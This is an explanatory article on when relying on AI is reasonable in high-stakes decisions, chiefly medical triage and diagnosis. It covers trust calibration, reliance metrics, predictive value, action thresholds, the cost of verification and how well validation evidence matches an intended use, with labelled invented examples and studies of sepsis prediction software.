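# When people can reasonably rely on AI for high-stakes decisions such as medical diagnosis

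## What trusting and relying on an AI system mean

People now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems at several points in medical decisions. Members of the public describe their symptoms to chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs) that developers train on text to produce answers in ordinary language. Hospitals and clinics give their staff software that summarises records, analyses scans or suggests a diagnosis. Insurers and public agencies use automated systems to sort claims and applications. In each case somebody acts on an output that they can rarely check in full, and a mistake may lead to a death or the loss of a livelihood. Whether acting on the output is reasonable depends on the decision as well as the system, because an answer that is good enough for one use can be dangerous in another.

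The AI output "this is probably not an emergency" can affect people in different ways. A man with a tight chest gets it from a chatbot after typing in his symptoms at eleven at night. A doctor sees it on her screen beside the notes of a patient she is about to examine. A woman who filled in a clinic's online form never sees it, but the clinic's software attached it to her request, and the staff gave her an appointment in nine days instead of a call that evening.

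The man can go to bed, go to hospital or phone a nurse. He knows how he feels, but he has no test results and probably no idea how often the sentence is wrong. The doctor can examine the patient, order a test and overrule the software. She has her own view, so her difficulty is knowing when to give it up. The woman could not choose anything that evening because nobody told her there was a choice. Later, she may be able to ask how the clinic reached its decision and demand that a person review it.

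People who ask an AI directly, professionals who work with one, and people affected by decisions others make with AI therefore need different advice, even when the software is the same.

### How many people this concerns

Many people ask AI about their health, as the man at home did. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had turned to an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Like him, 16% of adults had used AI to help decide whether to see a doctor or seek care. Tiffany Davis, a 42-year-old Texan interviewed for Associated Press' *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026), consults ChatGPT before she books appointments and said it lets her know "if something's serious or not". Of the people in KFF's poll who had asked about their physical health, 58% later followed up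 with a doctor. Some of the rest may have relied on the chatbot's answer alone. About a fifth of users gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking an AI, and nearly as many had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

KFF (2026) published a second poll in June, in which 29% of 2,480 adults reported using AI for health information monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The monthly and yearly figures come from different questions, so the small gap between them is not evidence that almost every user comes back each month. Exposure is probably wider than either figure, because many search engines now include AI-generated summaries in their results, and 68% of adults in the March poll had looked up health questions with a search engine.

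The best source on physicians' use of AI is the American Medical Association (AMA), the US professional body, which surveyed 1,692 physicians early this year. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% named at least one use of AI in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The AMA's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*, reports that 81% of physicians use AI. That figure is quoted more widely, but it includes the 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offers, and the survey report labels it "awareness or use". The rise to 72% is also hard to measure exactly because the AMA lengthened its list of uses and began to include partly completed questionnaires.

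Most of this use is for tasks other than diagnosis. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39% of doctors. Assistive diagnosis was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024.

Surveys can't count the people in the woman's position, because many don't know they are in it, but they can record what people would accept. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), 3% of US adults are open to AI making a diagnosis on its own, 47% are open to it if a human does a final review, and 41% are not open to it at all. For decisions on insurance claims, the shares are 5%, 38% and 46%. Eight states this year also limited insurers' ability to deny or reduce coverage based on AI alone, according to KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care*.

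### Trust matched to capability

Reliance is behaviour, and the man relies on the chatbot by going to bed. Trust is an attitude, and he trusts the chatbot if he accepts being vulnerable to its mistakes because he expects it to do well. Trustworthiness consists of the properties of the system, and of the people who run it, that would make his trust deserved for this particular use.

People often rely on an AI system without trusting it, or trust one without relying on it. Someone who cannot afford a hospital visit may rely on a chatbot that he barely trusts. A doctor may trust a tool but have no time to use it. The woman with the online form neither trusted nor relied on the software, but she carried the risk when the clinic relied on it.

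The standard account of how trust should relate to trustworthiness grew out of work on cockpits, ships and factories. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes trust as an attitude. People form beliefs about a machine from what they learn about it, and those beliefs shape how much they trust it. Trust then shapes their intention to use the machine, and they act on that intention if time and workload allow. Self-confidence also matters, since operators who are confident in their own skill but not in the machine tend to take manual control.

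Lee and See then draw a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. On the diagonal, trust matches capability. Above it lies overtrust, which leads to misuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Below the diagonal lies distrust, which leads to disuse, as when operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. (Lee and See call closeness to the diagonal "calibration". In the rest of this account the word keeps its statistical meaning, which concerns probabilities.)

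Trust should match an AI system's capability at each particular function, not just overall, and should change when that capability changes. For example, a chatbot might explain the terms in a lab report well but handle questions about chest pain badly. A user who trusted it equally for both would trust it too little with lab reports, too much with chest pain, or both, even if that level of trust suited its average performance.

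Lee and See describe three kinds of evidence that could help a person match their trust to a system's capabilities: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. The man at home has very little evidence of any of these kinds.

Lee and See's advice to designers is "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." Increasing everyone's trust helps people who trust a system less than its capability justifies, but it pushes everyone else into misuse or further into it. Trust is also easy to increase in ways unrelated to capability. In studies they review, a formal photograph of the author made a research article seem more trustworthy, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A fluent, kind paragraph about chest pain plausibly has the same effect. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI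 Alignment*, use a strict standard from earlier research, under which trust is warranted only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. By that standard, someone who trusts a chatbot because it writes well has unwarranted trust, even when its answer is right.

In KFF's March poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of people who had not. These levels of trust alone do not show which group's trust more closely matches how reliable the AI is. People who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, and being satisfied with the answers may increase that trust, but neither process tests whether the answers were correct.

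Benk and Sokol object more fundamentally to matching trust to capability, because it assumes a fixed list of options and a right answer to judge the system against. They imagine a hiker in fog who asks a decision tool for the best path. The tool correctly picks the shorter path, which has no shelter, and the hiker slips in a storm and injures his head. The recommendation was accurate, but "which path?" was perhaps the wrong question, since he could have waited or turned back. They think researchers have stretched the idea of matching trust to capability too far by applying it to fields such as medical diagnosis.

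Diagnosis looks like a mixed case. A hospital can usually find out whether the man is having a heart attack. Whether he should go in tonight also depends on his fear, the bill and the child asleep upstairs, and there is no answer key for that. The objection therefore applies mainly to the decision to go in, and much less to the question about his heart.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

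Some philosophers think people can rely on a machine, as they rely on a bridge, but cannot trust it. Lee and See quote two definitions of trust from Barber (1983) that show where the disagreement lies. The first defines trust as an expectation of technically competent performance, and the second as an expectation that someone has a moral obligation to put another person's interests above their own.

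The case against trusting machines rests on the moral sense of "trust". A doctor who sends a patient home because she wants to finish her shift has betrayed him, and he can resent her for it. A chatbot that gives the same bad advice has failed, but it hasn't betrayed him, because it had no obligation to him. Talking about trusting the chatbot applies a moral expectation to something that can't have obligations, and may let the developer and the hospital avoid responsibility.

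People do trust automation, and that trust helps explain how they use it, whether or not the automation deserves it. In one line of experiments that Lee and See describe, a time-series model of operators' changing trust accounted for between 60% and 86% of the variance in their reliance on the automation. Trust among humans also doesn't always depend on one person's goodwill. People trust engineers largely because of the training and regulation behind the role, and they may trust a medical device for similar reasons.

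This dispute matters little to someone deciding tonight whether to go to hospital, who needs to know whether the system is competent. It matters more after a mistake, when somebody has to take responsibility. The sceptics seem right on that point, which is a good reason to count the conduct of the people who run a system as part of its trustworthiness.

### Counting appropriate reliance

Researchers mostly learn about trust by asking people, but they can count how often people rely on a system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that tried to measure appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is called under-reliance.

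The obvious measure, how often people agree with the AI, cannot tell these apart. Someone who accepts everything scores 100%. Someone who would have given the same answer anyway also counts as relying. A better method records the person's answer before the advice arrives and again afterwards, and then looks only at the cases where the advice could have made a difference. Two fractions follow:

- **Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
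- **Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person kept their own right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Suppose the doctor sorts 200 patients into "emergency" and "not an emergency", first alone and then after seeing the software's answer. Her first answer and the software's are both right in 130 cases and both wrong in 20. In another 30, her first answer is wrong and the software's is right. She switches to the software's answer in 21 of these, so her RAIR is 70%. In the remaining 20, her first answer is right and the software's is wrong. She keeps her answer in 12 of these, so her RSR is 60%.

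Alone, she would have been right in 150 cases and the software in 160. Together they were right in 163. If she had followed the software's advice every time, her agreement with it and her RAIR would both have risen to 100%, but her RSR would have fallen to zero and she would have been right in only 160 cases. If she had accepted all the correct advice and rejected all the incorrect advice, she would have been right in 180. Neither fraction counts the 20 patients whom both she and the software got wrong, so a doctor can have excellent RAIR and RSR and still misdiagnose such patients.

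Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and neglect evidence against it, lowers RSR. Most of these experiments can't show how much it does so in doctors, because the participants in 20 of the 22 were novices. Calculating the fractions also requires a first opinion for comparison, which the man at home may not have.

### Measuring the system itself

How much reliance is appropriate depends on how often the system is right, and "how often" can mean several things. The invented counts below describe one system in two places, with 1,000 people in each.

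| | AI flags an emergency | AI answers "probably not an emergency" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At home:** emergency | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **At home:** no emergency | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| **Emergency department:** emergency | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| **Emergency department:** no emergency | 70 | 630 | 700 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags. It is 80% in both places (40 of 50 at home and 240 of 300 in the emergency department). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears. It is 90% in both places (855 of 950 at home and 630 of 700 in the emergency department). By these measures, the system performs equally well in both places.

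The man and the doctor need to know something else. They have an answer in front of them and want the probability that it is correct, which is its predictive value. At home, 865 people get the reassuring sentence and 10 of them have an emergency, so the sentence is right 98.8% of the time. In the emergency department 690 patients get it and 60 have an emergency, so it is right 91.3% of the time. The same words from the same system are wrong over seven times as often in the department, purely because emergencies are commoner there. With *p* for the share of people who have the condition, the general formula for a negative result is:

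predictive value = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ (specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*)

Alarms, by contrast, are correct more often in the department (240 of 310, about 77%) than at home (40 of 135, about 30%).

The 98.8% figure also makes the system look better than it is. Telling everyone at home "probably not an emergency" would be right for 95% of them, yet it would miss every emergency. The system misses one in five emergencies, which is much better but may still be far too many.

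A system that gives probabilities is well calibrated if they match how often the predicted events occur. If software assigns a 2% risk of an emergency to each of 500 people, about 10 of them should turn out to have one. Software that assigned 5% to all 1,000 people at home would be perfectly calibrated but not useful, because it would not distinguish those with an emergency from those without one. The calibration of the word "probably" can't be checked until someone gives it a number, because it fits both 98.8% and 91.3%. Even with that number, the man still needs an action threshold, the probability of an emergency above which going to hospital is better than staying at home.

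## How reliable an AI must be for a given decision

No level of accuracy makes an AI good enough for every decision. Working out how reliable it must be starts with five questions about the decision, before any assessment of the AI. They are answered here for the man with the tight chest.

1. What is the decision? He has to choose between going to hospital tonight and staying at home. The cause of the tightness is a separate question.
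2. How can it go wrong? He could stay at home with an emergency, or go in without one.
3. How bad is each mistake? Staying at home with an emergency could kill him. Going in without one costs him a night's sleep, a bill and perhaps some tests he didn't need.
4. Can he undo it? He can still go in an hour later if he feels worse, but the delay may have done lasting damage. A bill is easier to recover from.
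5. What would he do without the AI? He might phone a nurse, search the web, drive to hospital or simply go to bed.

The doctor would answer differently, not least because she can order a blood test before she commits herself.

### The available alternative

Accuracy figures don't answer the fifth question, what people would do without the system, and the answer can change whether relying on it is reasonable. In the invented counts for 1,000 people at home, the system misses 10 of the 50 emergencies and sends 95 other people to hospital unnecessarily. If all 1,000 would otherwise have stayed at home, the system gets 40 people to hospital who needed to be there. But if they would all have gone to hospital anyway, it keeps 10 people with an emergency at home and saves 855 others a trip. In that case it does more harm than good if a missed emergency is more than about 86 times as bad as a wasted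 trip, and most people would probably say a missed emergency is that much worse.

An AI doesn't have to be perfect to be useful, and how reliable it must be depends on what the person would do without it. Many of the people in KFF's March poll who turned to AI because of cost, or because they had no regular provider, may otherwise have had only a web search or no care. A chatbot much worse than a cardiologist could still help them. The same chatbot could harm someone who lives ten minutes from an emergency department and would otherwise have gone there.

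A chatbot can be compared with two different alternatives, and it may be better than one but not the other. A researcher who wants to know whether chatbots help the public should compare them with what people would have done otherwise. The man deciding tonight should compare the chatbot with the best option he can reach, including one he wouldn't have thought of. If a free nurse line is open, he should compare the chatbot with calling it, even if he would otherwise have gone to bed.

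Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that reliance should be judged by what a person could expect beforehand, not by how things turned out. A patient who sees the best doctor in the world and gets an unlucky result still chose well. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should follow the AI, but the usual definition of appropriate reliance counts this as over-reliance whenever the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld compare the AI only with the person's own judgement, but the same reasoning applies when the alternative is a nurse line or a specialist.

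A doctor's alternative to using the software is deciding alone, so the software has to add something to what she already knows. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of an AI's output as how much it could reduce expected loss if the person used it as well as possible. For a person deciding with AI help, the relevant measure is the combined value of the AI's output and their own knowledge. Software that reads a heart tracing very accurately adds little for a doctor who reads the same tracing just as well and makes the same mistakes.

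### The action threshold

The physicians Pauker and Kassirer worked out in 1975 how likely a disease must be before treating it is better than leaving it alone. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which needs only two quantities:

- *B* is the net benefit of acting on someone who has the condition: how much better off they are than if nobody had acted.
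- *C* is the net cost of acting on someone who doesn't have it: how much worse off they are than if nobody had acted.

If the probability of the condition is *p*, acting brings an expected gain of *p* × *B* and an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C*. Acting is better when the gain is larger. The two are equal at the action threshold:

*p* = *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*)

Only the ratio of *B* to *C* matters. The man has to say how many wasted trips to hospital he would accept to avoid staying home during one real emergency, but he doesn't have to put a price on his life.

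The threshold for treatment varies widely between conditions. Doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but want near certainty before they start chemotherapy for a suspicious patch in the lung, according to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies the same reasoning to referring a patient to a higher level of care, which is close to what the man has to decide for himself.

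Suppose for him *B* = 200*C*, so getting to hospital in an emergency is worth 200 wasted trips. The threshold is then 1 ÷ 201, or about 0.5%. These numbers and those below are invented to show the method, and nobody should use them to decide about real chest pain. The table shows what an "all clear" from an AI with 80% specificity would mean in three situations, with 1,000 people in each.

| Risk before asking | Sensitivity | People told "all clear" | Emergencies among them | Remaining risk | Stay at home? |
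|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 786 | 2 | about 0.25% | Yes |
| 10% | 90% | 730 | 10 | about 1.4% | No |
| 2% | 50% | 794 | 10 | about 1.3% | No |

Staying at home is reasonable only in the top row, even though the all clear is right more than 98% of the time in all three rows.

If the AI's specificity is 80% and his risk beforehand is 2%, an all clear brings his risk below the threshold only if the AI's sensitivity is at least about 80%. If his risk beforehand is 10%, the sensitivity must be at least 96%. A claim that a chatbot is "accurate enough for chest pain" therefore means little unless we know which patients it covers. Relying on the all clear also requires separate evidence that the sensitivity figure holds for people like him.

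An alarm, by contrast, can be worth acting on even when it is probably wrong. In the top row, the AI would flag 214 people, of whom only 18 have an emergency. Eleven out of twelve alarms would be wrong, but the man should still act on one, because an 8% risk is far above 0.5%.

Someone with a 2% risk would be right to go in without asking anyone, so the AI helps only because its all clear can change that decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease, and testing makes sense only between them. Below the lower one, disease is so unlikely that even a positive result shouldn't lead to treatment, and above the upper one, it is so likely that even a negative result shouldn't prevent treatment. For the invented AI with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, if asking it has no drawbacks, the useful range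 runs from a risk of about 0.1% to about 3.8%, so someone at 10% should go in whatever its answer.

### When an answer is worth checking

People can often check an answer before they act on it. Checking pays when

cost of the check < chance that the AI is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided

If an AI is wrong 3% of the time, a check finds 80% of its errors, and finding each one avoids a loss of 100 units, the check is worth up to 0.03 × 0.8 × 100 = 2.4 units. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the equivalent rule for upgrading from a weaker check to a stronger one, which weighs the extra cost against the extra errors found. In the same example, going from 80% to 95% detection would be worth only another 0.45 units.

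Deciding how long to keep checking is harder, because each further minute usually turns up fewer errors. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search. In his example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error when there is one and ten to fix it, while a missed error takes ten hours to deal with later. Checking then saves time on average if the AI is wrong more than about 0.85% of the time. A reviewer who checks for the best length of time lets through errors at that same 0.85% rate, whether the AI errs in 2% of cases or 20%, because a sensible reviewer checks a better AI less. A hospital that buys more accurate software may therefore get faster work but just as many mistakes. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumptions about how people find errors. With other patterns of detection, the rate of missed errors varies.

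Overestimating an AI's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks a fairly error-prone AI is ten times more reliable than it is loses 33.5 minutes per task, including time later lost to missed errors, while a reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses about seven minutes. Lijo also ran a small experiment in which one AI model reviewed briefs drafted by another. When he understated the drafter's error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures than when it had the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. The experiment tested only one AI model as the reviewer, so it doesn't show how people would respond.

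A person can ignore an AI's answer, check it or trust it. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) finds that checking is best when the AI's reliability is in a middle range. If the AI is nearly always wrong, checking wastes effort, and if it is nearly always right, the effort of checking outweighs the harm from the errors. This range narrows as checking takes more effort, and eventually disappears.

A lawyer can check a legal citation fairly easily by looking the case up. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT's free default model. GPT-5.1, the newest they tested, produced citations to invented or misnamed cases 6.57% of the time, compared with 1.23% for a model from mid-2024. At 6.57%, a five-minute check that catches every such case saves time on average if letting one through would waste more than about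 76 minutes.

Relying on AI review alone can have serious consequences. In a New York trademark case described in National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief didn't exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. After he filed further false citations, the judge entered judgment against his client and later ordered him to pay about $39,000.

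Looking up a cited case shows whether it exists, but someone has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Liu and colleagues planted errors in real briefs and tested whether AI systems could find them. The best system reliably caught invented cases but only 52.8% of wrong page references. *The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the work of checking AI output can cancel the time lawyers save by using it.

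A prognosis is much harder to check. If an AI tells a patient she probably has two years to live, she can't look that up. A second specialist can only offer another estimate, and even if the patient dies after nine months, the original estimate may have been a good one. A check has almost no chance of finding an error, so under the rule it has almost no value, however much is at stake. Anyone relying on the prognosis still needs evidence beforehand, and it has to come from the system's record with many similar patients.

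Fok and Weld think AI explanations help when they make the answer easier to check. They tabulate 29 experimental comparisons. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people using the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others they didn't, and in the remaining three they did better both with and without the explanation. Fok and Weld classified the studies already knowing the results, so the pattern still needs a proper test.

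*The Checking Problem* (2026) concludes that, for regulated firms, the effort of checking an AI's work may limit its usefulness more than the number of errors does. A date pulled from a form is easy to verify, but checking a judgement can take nearly as long as making it, so using the AI saves little time. How hard an answer is to check also depends on where the user lives. *Alignment Debt* (2025) points to intermittent connections, expensive mobile data and paywalled journals as obstacles.

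The man's most thorough check is the hospital visit he hoped to avoid. If catching an emergency is worth 200 trips, a remaining risk of 0.25% makes the visit worth about half a trip, so he should stay at home. At 1.4%, it is worth nearly three trips, so he should go. The checking rule and the action threshold give the same answer in both cases.

### Measuring reliance by its consequences

The two fractions introduced earlier, RAIR and RSR, measure a person's reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right, which the person didn't know at the time. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) instead compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

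The doctor with 200 patients followed the software in 29 of the 50 cases where they disagreed, a reliance level of 58%. She was right about 163 patients, and would have been right about 160 if she had always followed it. Guo and colleagues define the rational baseline as the better of two strategies, always following the AI or always following the human.

Now suppose the software marks each of its answers as confident or unsure. In the 50 cases where it disagreed with the doctor, it was right in 24 of the 30 marked confident and six of the 20 marked unsure. An ideal decision-maker would follow the confident answers and keep the doctor's answer in the rest. The rational benchmark is the number of patients this gets right, which is 168. The doctor could never have reached the 180 in the earlier example, because nothing on her screen completely separated good advice from bad.

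She therefore fell five patients short of the benchmark. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the software exactly 29 times would have been right about 167.4 patients on average. So 0.6 patients of the shortfall come from following the software slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 4.4 come from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. They divide both losses by the gap between baseline and benchmark, here eight patients. Telling this doctor to trust the software more would hardly help, because she mainly needs to get better at noticing when it is likely to be wrong.

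Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. As the original researchers had suspected, people followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from their opinions, so the study had little chance of showing people and AI doing better together.

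The method can also weight mistakes by their harm, which changes what counts as good reliance. Suppose the software flags an emergency in 100 patients whom the doctor would have sent home, and it is right about five. If she follows it every time, she gives up a correct answer 95 times, and her RSR for these patients is zero. But if a missed emergency is 200 times as bad as a needless work-up, she prevents 1,000 units of harm and causes 95. Following the software is then the better policy, even though it looks like severe automation bias when only right answers are counted.

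The method allows only two choices, the person's answer or the AI's, which is a serious limitation in medicine. A doctor who disagrees with her software can usually order another test or ask a colleague, and that is often best.

### Difficulties with the approach

People value the same harms differently. If the man dreads the bill and would accept only 50 wasted trips to catch one emergency, his threshold rises to about 2%, and staying at home becomes reasonable in all three rows of the table. Neither this ratio nor the earlier one is a mistake. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for such differences by weighting the harms of treatment in the formula, so that a patient who minds them twice as much needs twice the probability of disease before accepting treatment. Software that sorts patients for a clinic also has a threshold, but the clinic or the developer chose it. The clinic had to cover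 the cost of an extra call, but the woman with the online form was the one at risk if the software missed an emergency.

Doctors haven't widely used the threshold model, according to Djulbegovic and colleagues, because its thresholds often look implausibly different from the ones doctors act on. This may be because the calculations ignore patients' values, or because people apply the formula to the wrong kind of probability. Suppose 20% of people with a disease would develop a blood clot without treatment, and a drug prevents 80% of those clots but seriously harms 2% of the patients who take it. Treatment is worthwhile if a patient's chance of having the disease is above 12.5%, which is equivalent to a chance of a clot above 2.5%. An AI that reports a "5% risk" could mean either probability, and a doctor who compares it with the wrong threshold will make the wrong decision.

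Uncertain probabilities cause more trouble for the man, who knows neither his risk nor the AI's sensitivity. He can include some of this uncertainty in the calculation. If his risk beforehand is 2% and he thinks the sensitivity is equally likely to be 90% or 50%, an all clear leaves an average risk of about 0.76%, and he should go in. Staying at home would make sense only if he were at least about 75% sure that the sensitivity was 90%. Not knowing how good an AI is can therefore be reason enough not to act on its all clear, even if it is in fact very good. But these probabilities are themselves guesses, and someone who wants to stay at home can easily choose ones that justify it.

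Rare catastrophic errors are the hardest case. Suppose one system gives a slightly unhelpful answer 3% of the time, doing one unit of harm each time, and another gives a disastrous answer 0.1% of the time, doing 1,000 units. The second is more accurate, at 99.9% against 97%, but over 1,000 answers it does an average of 1,000 units of harm, while the first does 30. Weighting errors by their harm fixes this only if somebody knows how often the disasters happen. Lijo points out that to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below a given level, a test must find no errors in a number of answers equal to about three divided by that level. For a rate of one in 10,000, that is 30,000 answers. A test of 1,000 answers that finds no disasters can't rule out a rate of 0.3%, three times the second system's rate.

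AI can also repeat the same error across many decisions. *AI-Augmented Research* notes that everyone who reads the same AI summary gets the same mistake, and faulty dosing advice could likewise reach thousands of patients before anyone notices. An average error rate that treats decisions as independent hides this danger. When an error could kill and nobody has enough data to say how rare it is, requiring a separate check for that error, such as a hard limit on the dose, makes more sense than waiting for an average that would justify having no check.

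## Checking that the evidence fits the intended use

The calculations so far took the AI's sensitivity and specificity as given. Those figures come from tests on other people, often in another hospital and with an earlier version of the software. Developers offer a system for an intended use, which means a particular task, group of patients, kind of user and setting. A test result is good evidence for that use only to the extent that the test resembled that use.

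Anyone judging a test can ask six questions about it:

1. Did the testers give the system this task?
2. Were the patients like these?
3. Did the system get the same inputs?
4. Did the same kind of people use it?
5. Was it this version?
6. Did the testers compare its answers with an outcome that matters?

If the evidence doesn't fit the intended use, the system may still work, but nobody knows how often it will fail, even if its published accuracy is excellent and a regulator has cleared it.

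### How a mismatch causes errors

Two tasks can look almost the same but need very different levels of reliability. Software that scores mammograms (breast X-rays) for signs of cancer can be used to decide whether one or two radiologists should read an image, or whether any radiologist needs to. If the software wrongly gives a low score in the first task, a radiologist still reads the image and may see the tumour, but in the second task nobody reads it. Good results in the first task are therefore weak evidence that the software is reliable enough for the second.

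An AI tool's accuracy can vary between groups of patients even when the task is the same. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested software that warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Its specificity was 99.2% in patients under 34 but only 67.8% in patients over 69. A ward of patients over 69 that planned for the overall specificity of 87.6% would get more than twice as many false alarms as it expected. An earlier version of the software did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Very sick patients often have abnormal readings whether or not they have sepsis,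 so the readings are less useful for identifying which of them have it.

Missing inputs can also make a system look better in a test than it will be on the ward. The developer of the sepsis software advises hospitals to disregard its scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count has come back. When Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that advice in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they left out 30% of the patients with sepsis at the University of Michigan. They set the alarm there to catch 60% of the rest. Counting the excluded patients as missed lowers that figure to about 42%, though doctors may well have recognised many of the excluded patients without the software's help.

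The man with the tight chest also gives a chatbot less information than it might get in a test. A written test case might include his age, smoking history, blood pressure and heart tracing, but he types only "chest feels tight, should I worry". Doctors write such cases, whereas he is a member of the public, and a chatbot's exam scores don't predict how well members of the public do with its help.

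A new version of an AI system can behave very differently from the old one, even if the name stays the same. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares PreA, a Chinese chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist, with a copy its developers had trained further on recordings of 515 local consultations. Experts rated the original's diagnoses 4.67 out of 5 and the copy's 2.47. In 300 simulated cases, the copy failed to give a needed diagnosis 30% of the time. It had learned the shortcuts and unfriendly tone of rushed clinics. Newer versions aren't reliably better either, and invented legal citations increased between versions of ChatGPT.

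The same predictions can look more or less accurate depending on how the outcome is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, checked one set of scores for 198,494 hospital visits against three standard definitions of sepsis, which counted 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 cases. With the alarm set to balance misses against false alarms, 11.4% of alarms were correct under the first definition, 5.9% under the second and 6.8% under the third. A hospital that wants to improve its official quality score and one that wants to start antibiotics sooner could reasonably prefer different definitions, and would then disagree about how good the software is.

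### What each kind of evidence can rule out

The table runs from the weakest kind of evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | What testers do | What a good result rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam benchmark | Score the system on exam questions | Gross ignorance of medicine | Whether it can help with a real patient |
| Written cases | Give it case descriptions and compare its answers with experts' | Inability to reason from a tidy history | Missing or misleading facts, and the real mix of patients |
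| Retrospective external validation | Run it on old records from places or times that played no part in building it | A system that works only on its developer's data | Whether live data arrive in time and in the same form |
| Silent running | Run it on current patients but hide the output from staff | Failure on live data | How staff would respond |
| Observed use | Let people use it and record what happens | Obvious practical failures, such as alarms that everyone ignores | Whether the AI caused any change in patients' health |
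| Randomized trial with patient outcomes | Let chance decide which patients get care with the AI | Other explanations for a difference in health | Rare harms, other settings and later versions |

Evidence near the top of the table is more useful for rejecting a system than for accepting one. A chatbot that fails a medical exam probably shouldn't advise anyone about chest pain, but passing only shows that it can answer questions in which someone else has already picked out the relevant facts. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* describes a similar six-level scale that starts with technical performance and diagnostic accuracy and later covers effects on how doctors think and treat patients.

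One advantage of silent running over observed use is that the scores can't influence the outcome they are supposed to predict, because staff can't see them. A live alarm may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders are part of a common definition of sepsis, so the alarm could be counted as correct partly because it prompted them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, which used live alarms, although the recorded rate of sepsis didn't change after the new software arrived.

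Evidence from observed use can mislead more seriously when researchers compare patients before and after a system is introduced. Suppose a hospital records 100 sepsis patients one year, of whom 20 die. The next year it introduces an alarm, and staff become more alert. They record 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 50 mildly ill patients they would previously have overlooked, of whom one dies. Mortality falls from 20% to 14%, although the alarm has saved no one. Dutta and colleagues raise this objection to the only study they know of that suggested the Epic sepsis software improved outcomes. That study found 44% lower odds of death after the alarm was introduced, but it identified patients from billing codes.

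Randomization removes this problem because the same staff, habits and definitions apply to both groups. But a randomized trial can still measure the wrong outcome. A good silent run that counts missed heart attacks is better evidence about them than a randomized trial that measures how long appointments take.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score every 15 minutes from data already in the patient's record. If the score reaches a level the hospital has chosen, staff get an alarm.

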